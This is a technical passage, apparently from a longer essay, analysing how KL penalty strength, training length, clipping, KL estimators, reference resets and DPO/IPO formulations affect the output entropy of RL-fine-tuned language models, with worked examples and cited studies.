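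The step size η matters as much as the number of steps t. Halving η to 0.005 doubles the length of the unpenalized run to 339 steps. With a penalty, θ is very close to (1 − exp(−βηt))/β as long as ηβ is small, so θ again depends on η and t only through their product.

A very small β has almost no effect over a run of this length. At β = 0.001, the value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the model reaches 0.74 nats after about 170 steps, one step more than with no penalty. It would need about 100,000 steps to cover 63% of the distance to its optimum. The released model's entropy therefore depends almost entirely on training length and step size, and the optimum's near-zero entropy is a poor estimate of it.

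### Where real training departs from this model

A real model uses one set of parameters for all prompts, so an update on one prompt changes its answers to others. Training also estimates each update from a limited number of sampled answers. The step size η is not the learning rate that developers report.

Most training follows the ordinary gradient rather than the natural one, which changes the path as well as the speed. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives how the odds between two answers change when each answer has an adjustable score and the model turns the scores into probabilities:

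d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

where aᵢ is the answer's advantage, its reward minus the current average. Under the natural gradient, the right-hand side would be just aᵢ − aⱼ. The extra factors of probability mean that, among the wrong answers, common ones lose ground faster than rare ones.

In the running example, B therefore falls faster than D. When A reaches 0.784 under the ordinary gradient, B, C and D are at 0.096, 0.075 and 0.045, instead of the 0.108, 0.072 and 0.036 given by the exponential tilt. The odds of B against D have fallen from 3:1 to about 2.1:1, but the entropy is 0.75 nats, almost the same as under the exponential tilt, so it would be hard to tell the two training rules apart from entropy alone.

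### PPO runs with different penalties

In 2022, when RLHF with PPO was the standard recipe, Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI examined the relation between KL penalty and training length. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how far a developer can optimize against an imperfect reward model before true quality falls. Human ratings were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, then used PPO to optimize GPT-3 models against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

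For most runs they set the KL penalty to zero. In one set of experiments they varied it and found that the gold score depended only on the KL divergence the model had reached. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off earlier. They compared this effect to early stopping, which is roughly what the exact calculation predicts.

The match is incomplete, though, because runs with a penalty had higher proxy scores than runs without one at the same KL divergence. This could not happen in the exact model, where equal divergence would mean equal probabilities and therefore equal scores. The exponential tilt has the highest expected reward possible for its divergence, so some of the unpenalized runs' divergence must have come from changes that did not raise the proxy score. The equivalence Gao and colleagues observed therefore holds for the gold score but not for the whole model.

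They also found that without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of steps. The natural gradient reproduces this early in training. For a small tilt, the divergence is about θ² Var(r)/2, where θ = ηt and the variance is taken under the reference model. In the running example, that is 0.03 nats after 50 steps and 0.12 after 100. The growth later slows because, with only four answers, the divergence can't exceed −ln 0.4, or 0.92 nats. A language model has far more possible answers and can drift much further.

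Gao and colleagues warned that their result on the KL penalty could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, for which they mostly used PPO's defaults. They also pointed out that PPO implicitly penalizes moving away from a recent version of the model, which slows its divergence from the starting model even when the explicit penalty is zero. So when a training report says that no KL penalty was used, something else may still have slowed the drift.

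Later work has refined the gold-score curve more than the comparison between penalties and steps. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) limited the divergence directly and varied the amount of preference data used to train the proxy. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and optimized by best-of-n selection or by tilting the reference distribution. The gain in gold reward grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in the data and K is the permitted KL divergence. A developer with more data can therefore benefit from a larger divergence, so a large drift from the reference does not by itself indicate carelessness. These experiments do not test whether PPO runs with different lengths and penalties produce the same model.

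### How entropy falls without a penalty

Research on reasoning models has since provided much more evidence on training with β = 0. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems with verifiable rewards. They set the KL coefficient to zero by default. In every experiment, next-token entropy, averaged over the model's answers to training prompts, dropped sharply at the start and then kept falling towards zero.

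On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the performance improvement came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, 94% of the entropy loss had occurred. A developer who stopped at step 200 would release a noticeably less predictable model than one who finished the run, even though both used β = 0. Between steps 800 and 2,400, entropy fell so little that a developer could hardly use it to tell how long training had lasted.

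Their explanation rests on the same covariance as the derivative of entropy for a tilted distribution. Under the natural policy gradient, the change in entropy over one small step is approximately

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(ln π, A),

where A is the advantage and the covariance is over the model's own tokens at one position. Ordinary policy gradients lead to a similar expression that gives likely tokens extra weight.

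Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training. Base models tend to be confident where they are right, so the rewarded tokens are usually the likely ones. The reward therefore mostly reinforces the model's existing preferences, which lowers entropy. A weaker penalty isn't needed to explain the drop. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) add in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that entropy falls even when each update uses only samples from the current model, and that taking several updates on the same samples empirically makes the drop worse.

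Excluding some tokens from training can make entropy rise instead of fall. In *UloRL* (2025), entropy gradually fell in the ordinary runs of all three models tested, but rose when training skipped tokens in correct answers to which the model already gave a probability above a high threshold. Raising the sampling temperature during training has a weaker effect. According to earlier work cited in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), it delays entropy collapse without preventing it.

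Cui and colleagues also fitted a simple relation between validation performance R and entropy H:

R = −a exp(H) + b.

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. Since exp(H) is the number of equally likely choices with the same entropy, performance rises linearly as the effective number of next-token choices falls, and reaches its ceiling, b − a, when the entropy is zero. Two constants were enough to fit more than 200 measurements from a run, and early measurements could predict later performance.

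However, the relation applies to runs without an entropy or KL intervention. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several methods, some designed to control entropy, on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and finds that their accuracy rankings do not follow their entropy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training and still scored 61.0% at the smaller size and 71.0% at the larger on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. The best score at the larger size was 77.2%, from DAPO, a variant of GRPO. So without knowing which method the developer chose, a reader cannot use a released model's accuracy to correct for training length and then attribute the remaining difference in entropy to β.

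An outsider also can't measure a model's entropy during training, only its final value. Petrenko and colleagues found that test accuracy rose with total entropy over training, and that a difference confined to the last few steps had little effect on performance. Two models with similar training histories could differ in final entropy because one developer trained slightly longer.

### Clipping and numerical precision

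PPO and GRPO use clipping to limit how far each update can move the model. The algorithm samples a batch of answers and then often takes several gradient steps on them. At each step, it computes the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when sampled. A token stops contributing to the update if its advantage is positive and its ratio is above 1 + ε_high, or if its advantage is negative and its ratio is below 1 − ε_low. Developers traditionally set both ε_high and ε_low to 0.2.

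These limits affect common and rare tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, because that would take it above 1, so the upper limit never restrains it. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012. The upper limit therefore holds back rare tokens that training would otherwise promote, which lowers entropy. The lower limit mostly keeps rare tokens from falling further, which raises entropy.

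Park and colleagues proved that the two limits have these opposite effects when one token at each position has nearly all the probability, which is usual in a trained language model. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school mathematics problems, one token had at least 99% of the probability at 63% of positions before reinforcement learning and at 86% after 360 steps.

They then tested the effect with random rewards. Such rewards favour no answer on average, so the tilt at the optimum is zero and the reward should not change entropy. With both limits at 0.2, entropy still fell in models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. It stayed roughly constant when training started from random weights, where no token dominates. Estimating β from one of the collapsed models with the closed form would give a definite number, even though the optimizer caused the entire change. The two limits also had opposing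 effects in runs with a KL term.

In a more controlled test with real rewards, Park and colleagues copied a model and its optimizer state partway through training. From that same starting point, they made one further update with each clipping setting and measured entropy on identical text. The table gives the results relative to an update with no clipping. The last row sums the effect of the lower limit alone (+0.54) and the effect of then adding the upper limit (−1.48).

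| Clipping in one update | Change in entropy (thousandths of a nat) |
|---|---|
| Lower limit only | +0.54 |
| Upper limit only | −1.57 |
| Both limits | −0.94 |

Each difference is tiny, but a run has hundreds or thousands of updates. In full runs with real rewards, removing the upper limit left entropy higher, and removing the lower limit left it lower. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing the upper limit hardly changed average accuracy on four mathematics tests (38.2% against 38.0%), but the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 53.5% to 58.5%. The extra variety was therefore useful, and it came from a setting independent of β.

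DAPO uses this asymmetry by raising ε_high to 0.28 while keeping ε_low at 0.2, which gives rare tokens more room to grow. Petrenko and colleagues found that these values stabilized entropy during training. They also proved that a PPO update leaves the entropy at a given position between (1 − ε_low) and (1 + ε_high) times its previous value. If the four answers in the running example were single tokens and both limits were 0.2, entropy would take at least three rounds of sampling to fall from 1.28 to 0.74 nats. The bound restricts how fast entropy can collapse but not how far, since ten rounds could still remove 89% of it.

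The number format used in training can also affect entropy. Training software often rounds log-probabilities to BF16, a 16-bit format with few significant digits. Petrenko and colleagues show that this rounding biases the ratio of new to old probability upwards. Rare tokens with a positive advantage then hit the upper clipping limit sooner, and tokens with a negative advantage can fall further before they hit the lower one. This has the same effect as setting ε_low above ε_high, the reverse of DAPO, and lowers entropy. Computing the log-probabilities in full precision removes the bias. Two developers could publish identical values of β, learning rate, clipping limits and number of steps, and still release models with different entropy because their software rounds differently.

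### Collapse among equally good answers

The closed form keeps the odds between equally rewarded answers at their reference values, and so does the exact natural gradient. GX-Chen and colleagues nevertheless saw models settle on one of two numbers that earned the same reward. The ordinary gradient explains part of this. If A and B are both correct, they have the same advantage a, and the formula for the odds becomes

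d/dt ln(p_A/p_B) = a(p_A − p_B).

The right-hand side is positive whenever A is ahead and some answers are still wrong, so A gains on B. The wider gap then makes A gain faster relative to the remaining advantage. In the running example, the odds of A against B rise from 1.33 to 1 at the start to about 1.7 to 1 when 90% of answers are correct and 4.4 to 1 when 99% are. At 99%, the entropy is 0.54 nats. The natural gradient leaves the odds unchanged and would give 0.74 nats at the same success rate. If training continued indefinitely, B's probability would approach zero.

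*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues from this feedback that collapse is inevitable whatever the optimization algorithm. This claim is too strong for answers with exactly equal rewards, because their relative odds stay constant under the natural gradient. The feedback depends on both the objective and how the optimizer follows its gradient. Most language-model training uses ordinary gradients, though, so the warning still applies in practice.

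Sampling noise can decide which answer a model converges on. Suppose a model gives the outputs 1 and 2 equal probability, both earn full reward, and a group of eight samples contains five 1s, two 2s and one invalid output. The seven valid samples have the same positive advantage, so the update reinforces 1 five times and 2 twice. The next group will probably contain more 1s than 2s. A different draw could have favored 2, which may be why some runs ended on the number that the starting model produced less often.

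Recovery then becomes difficult, because training cannot directly reinforce an answer that it hasn't sampled. An answer whose probability has fallen to 2% is missing from about 85% of groups of eight samples. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement-learning failures, describes the same loop for whole behaviours. A model that explores less finds fewer new successes, so training reinforces an even narrower set.

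The outcome-collapse paper tested its account in a small grid world with several equally good destinations. GRPO put most of its probability on a single destination, even with an entropy bonus. The paper then tested a version that divides each reward by how often its outcome appeared in the group, which cancels the advantage of being common. This version found all the destinations in the two-dimensional grid and came about nine times closer to the target distribution. A grid world is far simpler than a language model, but the equally good destinations rule out unequal rewards as the cause of the collapse.

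Larger models can lose entire methods of solving a problem in this way. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, define a strategy as a group of answers that training tends to reinforce or suppress together, and find that these groups match recognizable solution methods fairly well. They trained Qwen and Phi models with five recipes: GRPO, two of its variants, GRPO with a KL penalty, and GRPO with a related penalty. With all five, accuracy on a mathematics competition improved and then dropped abruptly, and tests with different prompts indicated that the models had lost access to alternative strategies. A developer who noticed the drop would presumably release an earlier version, so the choice of stopping point would again affect the entropy.

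Huang and colleagues prove that no fixed β can always prevent this, because reward gaps change the odds between strategies exponentially, just as they change the odds between answers. Correct answers all earn the same reward, but strategies can differ in how often they succeed. If one strategy works 90% of the time and another works 80% of the time, the odds formula multiplies the odds of the first over the second by 2.7 when β = 0.1, and by e¹⁰, about 22,000, when β = 0.01.

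## What the penalty coefficient means in practice, and how entropy responds to it

The calculations so far treat β as a fixed number that multiplies the KL divergence from a fixed reference model. Real training software departs from this in several ways, so two developers can publish the same β but constrain their models to very different degrees.

### Adaptive coefficients and replaced reference models

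In some early RLHF work, β changed throughout training. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), either fixed β or chose a target for the KL divergence and let a controller adjust β to reach it. After each batch, the controller computed the relative error

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2,

and multiplied β by 1 + 0.1e. So β rises when the model has drifted too far and falls when it has room to move. It changes by at most 2% per update, which means that a tenfold increase takes about 116 updates.

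With a controller like this, β is an outcome of training. Suppose the KL target in the running example is 0.31 nats. The controller brings β to 0.59 if answer A earns a reward of 1 and to 5.9 if it earns 10, and the trained model is the same in both cases. The KL target is a better measure of the constraint than β, but it doesn't determine the entropy either. If D earns the reward instead of A, the same target gives the trained model an entropy of 1.31 nats, slightly more than the reference model's 1.28.

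Other developers keep β constant and replace the reference model. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero with β set to 0.001 and made the current model the new reference every 400 steps (*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, 2025). Over 10,400 steps, the penalty was therefore measured against 26 references in turn. *ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, describes a similar reset for long runs, used because the KL term can come to dominate the loss as the model moves away from a fixed reference, after which the model hardly improves.

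Each reset lets the tilt start growing again from the current model. If training reaches the penalized optimum before every reset, k stages give a total tilt of k/β. Ten stages at β = 5.9 end with A at 0.784, the same as after a single stage at β = 0.59. The final divergence is only 0.0025 nats from the latest reference, but 0.31 nats from the original model. With enough resets, entropy can fall to zero at any β, because the penalty limits how far each stage moves the model but not the total movement.

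### The penalty in the reward or in the loss

Developers cannot compute the KL divergence over all possible answers, so training software estimates it from samples. The simplest estimator, K1, is ln(π/π_ref) for each sampled answer. GRPO uses K3, π_ref/π − ln(π_ref/π) − 1, which varies less from sample to sample.

The software can use either estimator in two places. It can subtract the estimate from the answer's reward, as early RLHF systems did with K1, or add it to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, as GRPO does with K3. The placement matters because a change in the model's parameters affects the average penalty in two ways. It changes how often the model produces each answer, which only a penalty in the reward captures, and it changes the estimate for each answer, which only a penalty in the loss captures.

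For K1, the first effect is the whole of the true gradient. The second averages to zero:

Σ π(y) ∇ ln π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

When a developer puts the K1 estimate of KL divergence directly in the loss, the reference model drops out of the penalty's gradient. The remaining terms cancel on average because the probabilities always add up to 1. The developer can therefore set β to 0.05 or 1 and, on average, train with no penalty.

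In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested all four combinations of estimator and placement. They trained the open models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems with a verifiable reward, using β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. To isolate the effect of the estimators, they sampled fresh answers from the current model for every update. The table summarizes the results.

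| Estimator and placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss (GRPO) | Biased | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, the Qwen run at β = 0.05 was stable and performed about as well as a run with no penalty, as expected from the algebra. Several other runs were unstable, and Llama was stable only at β = 0.1. Shah and colleagues suggest that the term adds noise to each update, even though it is zero on average. A run with K1 in the loss could use a β of 1 and still have no effective constraint keeping the model close to the reference.

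They attribute the collapse with K3 in the reward to high bias and variance. The running example shows which way the bias can push. With A at 0.784, each estimator deducts the following amounts, multiplied by β:

| Estimator | Deducted from A | Deducted from B, C or D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.67 | −1.02 | 0.31 |
| K3 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.31 |

K1 lowers the reward for A, which has become more common than in the reference model, and raises it for answers that have become rarer, which pulls the model back toward the reference. K3 is never negative, so it lowers the reward for every answer, and here it does so most for the answers that training has already made rarer. The penalty then pushes in the same direction as the reward, so a larger β makes the model narrower. In this setup, low entropy could even indicate a large β.

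Putting K3 in the loss also gives the wrong gradient, but the error is milder. Shah and colleagues find that the gradient follows the reversed divergence that Vojnovic and Yun identified in GRPO, applied at each token of text the current model has written. Training with K3 in the loss was stable, but K1 in the reward gave better results. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores with K1 in the reward were on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%.

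In the two stable setups, Qwen's entropy also differed, staying lower with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss on both mathematics and biology questions. Shah and colleagues say that this does not directly explain the difference in scores. But because entropy differed between the setups, a reader who compares the entropy of two models also needs to know where each developer put the penalty. In common open-source training libraries, one or two configuration options control this, and a developer could easily leave them out of a technical report.

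These results also depend on fresh samples. Large training runs are often asynchronous, so some answers come from a version of the model several updates old. None of the four combinations then gives the correct gradient. In asynchronous tests at β = 0.005, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss each kept training stable, while runs with no penalty became unstable. But with fresh samples on a code-reasoning task, the run with no penalty performed best.

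### Sums, averages and clipped log-ratios

The log-ratio of a whole answer is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. A developer can base the penalty on either that sum or the average per token. If an answer has 500 tokens, each with a log-ratio of 0.01, the sum is 5 and the average is 0.01. At β = 0.1, the penalty based on the sum is 0.5, half the value of a correct answer, and the penalty based on the average is 0.001. Using the average is the same as dividing β by the number of tokens in the answer.

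This applies only when the developer averages the penalty, but not the reward, over the tokens. GRPO's usual formulas average both, so their ratio stays the same, apart from the effect of GRPO's reward normalization.

Training code may also clip log-ratios so that a few unusual tokens can't dominate an update. Once a log-ratio reaches the limit, the penalty stops growing. Suppose the limit in the running example is ±0.5. The penalty can then offset a reward gap of at most β × (0.5 + 0.5), which is 0.59 at β = 0.59. That is less than A's lead of 1, so A's probability climbs towards 1 instead of stopping at 0.784. A real limit would be much wider, but a small β can make even a wide limit matter. At β = 0.001 and a limit of ±20, the penalty can offset a gap of only 0.04.

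### Hints that weaken the penalty

If a model almost never solves a difficult problem, it learns almost nothing from a verifiable reward. Developers sometimes respond with enriched sampling, in which they give the model a hint or the start of a solution while it generates its training answers. They then compute the update as if the model had produced these answers without help.

Kim and Barke (2026), in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, work out what this does to the objective. If π(y) is the probability of an answer without help and q(y) its probability with the hint, the update behaves as if the reward were

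R′(y) = R(y) × q(y)/π(y).

In one example, a hint raises the probability of one correct answer from 1% to 10% and lowers that of another from 4% to 2%. Both earn a reward of 1, but the effect on training is the same as if they had earned 10 and 0.5. Developers can correct this by weighting each sample by π/q, its probability without the hint divided by its probability with it. Many published methods omit the correction or limit the weights, because a few very large weights can make training erratic.

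When the hint multiplies the probability of every rewarded answer by the same factor α, the reward term is also multiplied by α, but the KL penalty is unchanged. This is equivalent to dividing β by α. Kim and Barke simulated training on a task small enough to compute exact gradients, with α between 1/16 and 64. When α was above 1, the original objective peaked at around step 70 and then fell, while the distorted objective kept rising. A developer who monitored only the enriched samples would have seen steady progress. The raw reward also ended higher in these runs, so the weaker constraint was not necessarily worse.

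In a real run α would not stay constant, because the hint adds less as the model improves. Suppose a hint always leads to answer A. The effective reward for A is then 1 divided by the model's current probability of giving A unaided, so it falls from 2.5 at the start to 1.28 when that probability reaches 0.784. Training settles at 0.784 if β is 0.75, whereas without hints β would have to be 0.59 to give the same result.

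But a weaker effective penalty doesn't always mean less variety. Kim and Barke also trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems that it rarely solved. Without enrichment, the model collapsed towards the few problems it could already sometimes solve. Enriched sampling, even without the correction, showed it a wider range of successes and delayed or prevented the collapse.

### Sweeps of β within one pipeline

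These complications matter least in a controlled sweep, where the experimenter knows the whole pipeline and changes only β. The exact formula then supports the usual inference as long as the rewarded answers were already likely. In the running example, doubling β from 0.59 to 1.18 raises the entropy at the optimum from 0.74 to 1.07 nats. Cui and colleagues found that models tend to be confident where they are right, which suggests that rewarded answers are often likely to begin with.

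In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues ran such a sweep and found the opposite. They fine-tuned Meta's open model LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with PPO, using a reward that included a KL penalty with the SFT model as the reference. To measure diversity, they sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and compared the summaries' wording, meaning (using embeddings), and how often they contradicted or implied one another.

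When Kirk and colleagues used their usual β of 0.05, the RLHF model's summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, with no clear difference on the third measure. They then raised β to see whether they could recover some of the variety by giving up some quality. Raising β lowered quality, as expected, but it also lowered diversity.

The closed form can't explain lower diversity at larger penalties over the full range of β, because a large enough penalty would bring the model back to the SFT model, which is more varied. The cause may be how training responded to the larger penalty, as with the estimators that Shah and colleagues tested. Kirk and colleagues measured the diversity of sampled text, which need not follow entropy exactly. Still, a reader who took lower diversity as a sign of a weaker penalty would have ranked the runs in this pipeline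 in the wrong order.

A second comparison looks better for the penalty, though it measures training stability and accuracy instead. In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 8,523 competition mathematics problems. Their standard GRPO runs used β = 0.001, the value DeepSeek had used. With β raised to 0.04, training ran much longer before it collapsed, but accuracy was far lower. They attribute the lower accuracy to the model staying too close to its starting point.

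"Collapse" here means a sudden loss of accuracy. Lu and colleagues note that it often came with sharp spikes in token entropy, so a penalty that prevents collapse could leave the model with lower entropy than an unpenalized run that had collapsed. They also trained for longer without a KL penalty by mixing 13 or 35 prompt templates. Some of their runs kept improving for more than 2,000 steps, whereas the comparison methods collapsed after roughly 400 to 1,500. Entropy was smoother with the mixed templates, but not consistently higher.

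Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, provide the clearest numbers on entropy itself. An intrinsic reward comes from the model's own confidence, with no program to check the answer. Training on one therefore rewards low entropy directly, which makes it a severe test of the penalty. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems with four such rewards and compared β = 0 with β = 0.005. For two of the rewards, they give the final entropy, estimated from the average log-probability of the tokens in sampled answers:

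| What the reward measures | Final entropy, β = 0 | Final entropy, β = 0.005 | Final accuracy, β = 0 | Final accuracy, β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.006 | 0.145 | 13.9% | 14.2% |
| Lead of the likeliest token over the next | 0.005 | 0.318 | 13.3% | 14.1% |

The penalty left far more entropy in both cases, and this is the best evidence for the inference. But entropy was about 1.05 early in training, so even the penalized models lost 86% and 70% of it. With a third reward, the penalty slowed the loss of entropy, but accuracy still fell from a peak of 15.0% to 13.0% by step 80. With the fourth reward, the penalized model had lower final accuracy than the unpenalized one.

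Part of the difference in the table may also come from training length. The unpenalized runs lasted 150 to 170 steps. At step 100, their entropy across the four rewards was still between 0.10 and 0.21, a range that includes the first penalized result. When Jin and colleagues used that result's reward with no penalty and varied the sampling temperature, entropy ended at about 0.12 to 0.14, which an outsider could hardly distinguish from the penalized run's 0.145.

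The reward had a larger effect than β. A GRPO run with a verifiable reward and no KL penalty still had an entropy of 0.92 at step 100. Someone who compared that model with either penalized model in the table, without knowing the rewards, would wrongly conclude that the GRPO run had the stronger penalty.

### How far a drop in entropy should change one's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh this evidence. The numbers that follow are hypothetical. Suppose a reader thinks the developer is equally likely to have used a weak or a strong penalty, and then sees a large drop in entropy. The weight the reader should give the drop depends on how often it would occur under each penalty.

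If the reader knows the pipeline well, a drop might appear in 80% of runs with a weak penalty and 20% of runs with a strong one. The probability of a weak penalty is then

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%.

If the pipeline is unknown, many runs with a nominally strong penalty will also show a drop, because of a large reward scale, a long run, repeated changes of reference model or an estimator that doesn't work as intended. Suppose this raises the second figure from 20% to 70%. The probability of a weak penalty is then

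0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 53%.

A reader who measures a released model's output entropy learns almost nothing about the strength of its KL penalty. Testing the same model on more prompts won't add much, because one pipeline produced all of its answers, so the same hidden cause could lower the entropy on every prompt.

A reader may still have good reason to expect a weak penalty. Lu and colleagues point out that three well-known successors to GRPO (DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO) drop the KL term. If 90% of comparable developers use a weak penalty or none, the same drop in entropy raises the probability that this developer did so from 90% to 91%. A reader who concludes that the penalty was weak or absent is then probably right, but nearly all the support for that conclusion comes from knowing what developers usually do.

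## Direct preference optimization and the sharpness of preference data

Direct preference optimization (DPO) also has a coefficient β, but training doesn't estimate a KL divergence or sample from the model. The KL penalty enters only through the objective from which the loss is derived. To recover β from a DPO-trained model, an outsider needs to know how strongly the annotators agreed and, in many cases, how long training lasted.

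### From the penalized optimum to a loss on pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the closed-form optimum of penalized training and solve it for the reward:

r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z.

They put this reward into the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that developers use to fit reward models. A person then prefers answer y_w to answer y_l with probability σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The term β ln Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels, which leaves

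P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(β × gap),

gap = ln[π*(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − ln[π*(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)].

DPO replaces π* with the model being trained and minimizes the average of −ln σ(β × gap) over the labelled pairs. The model's log-ratios, multiplied by β, serve as the reward model.

β therefore sets the exchange rate between log-ratios and votes. A gap of 1 corresponds to 73% of votes for y_w at β = 1 but only 52% at β = 0.1, so with a small β the model has to move much further from the reference to match a given level of agreement.

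Suppose annotators prefer y_w in a share p of comparisons. The average loss for the pair is then −p ln σ(β × gap) − (1 − p) ln σ(−β × gap), which is smallest when σ(β × gap) = p. Solving for the gap gives

gap = logit(p)/β, where logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)].

In the running example, the gap between A and each of the other answers is 1.69. If annotators prefer A to each of the others equally often and have no preference among B, C and D, any of these combinations produces the same trained model:

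| β | Share of comparisons A wins | Gap | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.5% | 1.69 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 1.69 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 54% | 1.69 | 0.74 |

A developer with a strong penalty and near-unanimous annotators therefore releases the same model as one with a weak penalty and annotators who only slightly prefer A. When β is small, slight changes in agreement change the entropy a lot. At β = 0.1, raising A's share from 54% to 60% lowers the entropy from 0.74 to 0.14 nats.

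This ambiguity is narrower than the one in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a developer can multiply every reward by ten. In DPO the votes fix the scale of the reward, so someone with the preference data could measure p and solve for β if training had reached its optimum. The released model alone gives only the ratio of logit(p) to β.

Agreement also depends on which pairs the developer keeps. It is higher when a clearly good answer is paired with a clearly bad one than when both answers are good. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes several methods that preserve variety by adjusting the data or the objective. DivPO favours high-quality but rare answers when selecting training data, and another method gives unusual answers more weight in the objective. Such choices can change the trained model's entropy while β stays the same.

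### Pairs with one fixed winner

As p approaches 1, logit(p) grows without limit. Moving from 99% to 99.9% agreement widens the optimal gap as much as moving from 50% to 91%. If y_w wins every comparison, the optimal gap is infinite for any positive β, and the losing answer's optimal probability is zero.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument against DPO and adds that labels can be unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer y_w, five independent labels will all favour it about a third of the time, and a single label is always unanimous. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) makes the related criticism that DPO-style methods treat labels as certain although human judgments vary.

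To test the argument, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues used DPO to train a model with three possible answers. The training data had one comparison for each pair of answers, and the comparisons ranked the answers consistently. After 18,000 steps, the model put all the probability on the top answer at every penalty strength they tried. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), maximizing the reward with no KL term also puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answer. So when each pair always has the same winner, DPO with any β ends at the same result as training with no penalty.

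They also suggest why RLHF with a separate reward model may be less affected. Fitting unanimous labels exactly would require infinite rewards there too, but developers regularize the reward model and it underfits, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model. However, a large language model shares its parameters across prompts, so conflicting labels on similar prompts can partly offset each other and keep the gap finite.

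When the optimum is infinitely far away, the outcome depends on how fast the gap grows and when the developer stops training. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has size β/(1 + exp(β × gap)). The β in the numerator slows training when β is small, and the exponential slows it as the gap widens. Optimizers such as Adam divide each step by the recent size of the gradients, which removes much of the numerator's effect.

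In the next table, the gap is the only adjustable quantity, and A wins every comparison. Every run lasts as long as the run with β = 1 takes to reach 0.74 nats. The last column removes the β in the numerator, as a rough approximation to Adam.

| β | Entropy with plain gradient descent (nats) | Entropy with rescaled gradients (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.36 |

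With plain gradient descent, a smaller β leaves more entropy, contrary to the usual inference. A smaller β does leave less entropy when the gradients are rescaled, but differences in training length can easily outweigh this effect. The run with β = 1 reaches the same four probabilities as the run with β = 0.1 after only 1.7 times as much training. If training continued indefinitely, the entropy would fall to zero in every row.

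### IPO and its critics

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces logit(p) in the objective with p. Since p can't exceed 1, the optimal gap stays finite. For a pair with a recorded winner, the IPO loss is smallest when the gap is 1/(2β). If A beats each of the other answers in the data, IPO reaches the running example's probabilities at β = 0.295, and further training doesn't change them.

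But papers on IPO define β differently, so published values can't be compared without checking the formula. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024), the loss has its minimum at a gap of 1/β, so the same model requires β = 0.59. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) multiplies the KL divergence by 1/β, so a larger β there means a weaker penalty.

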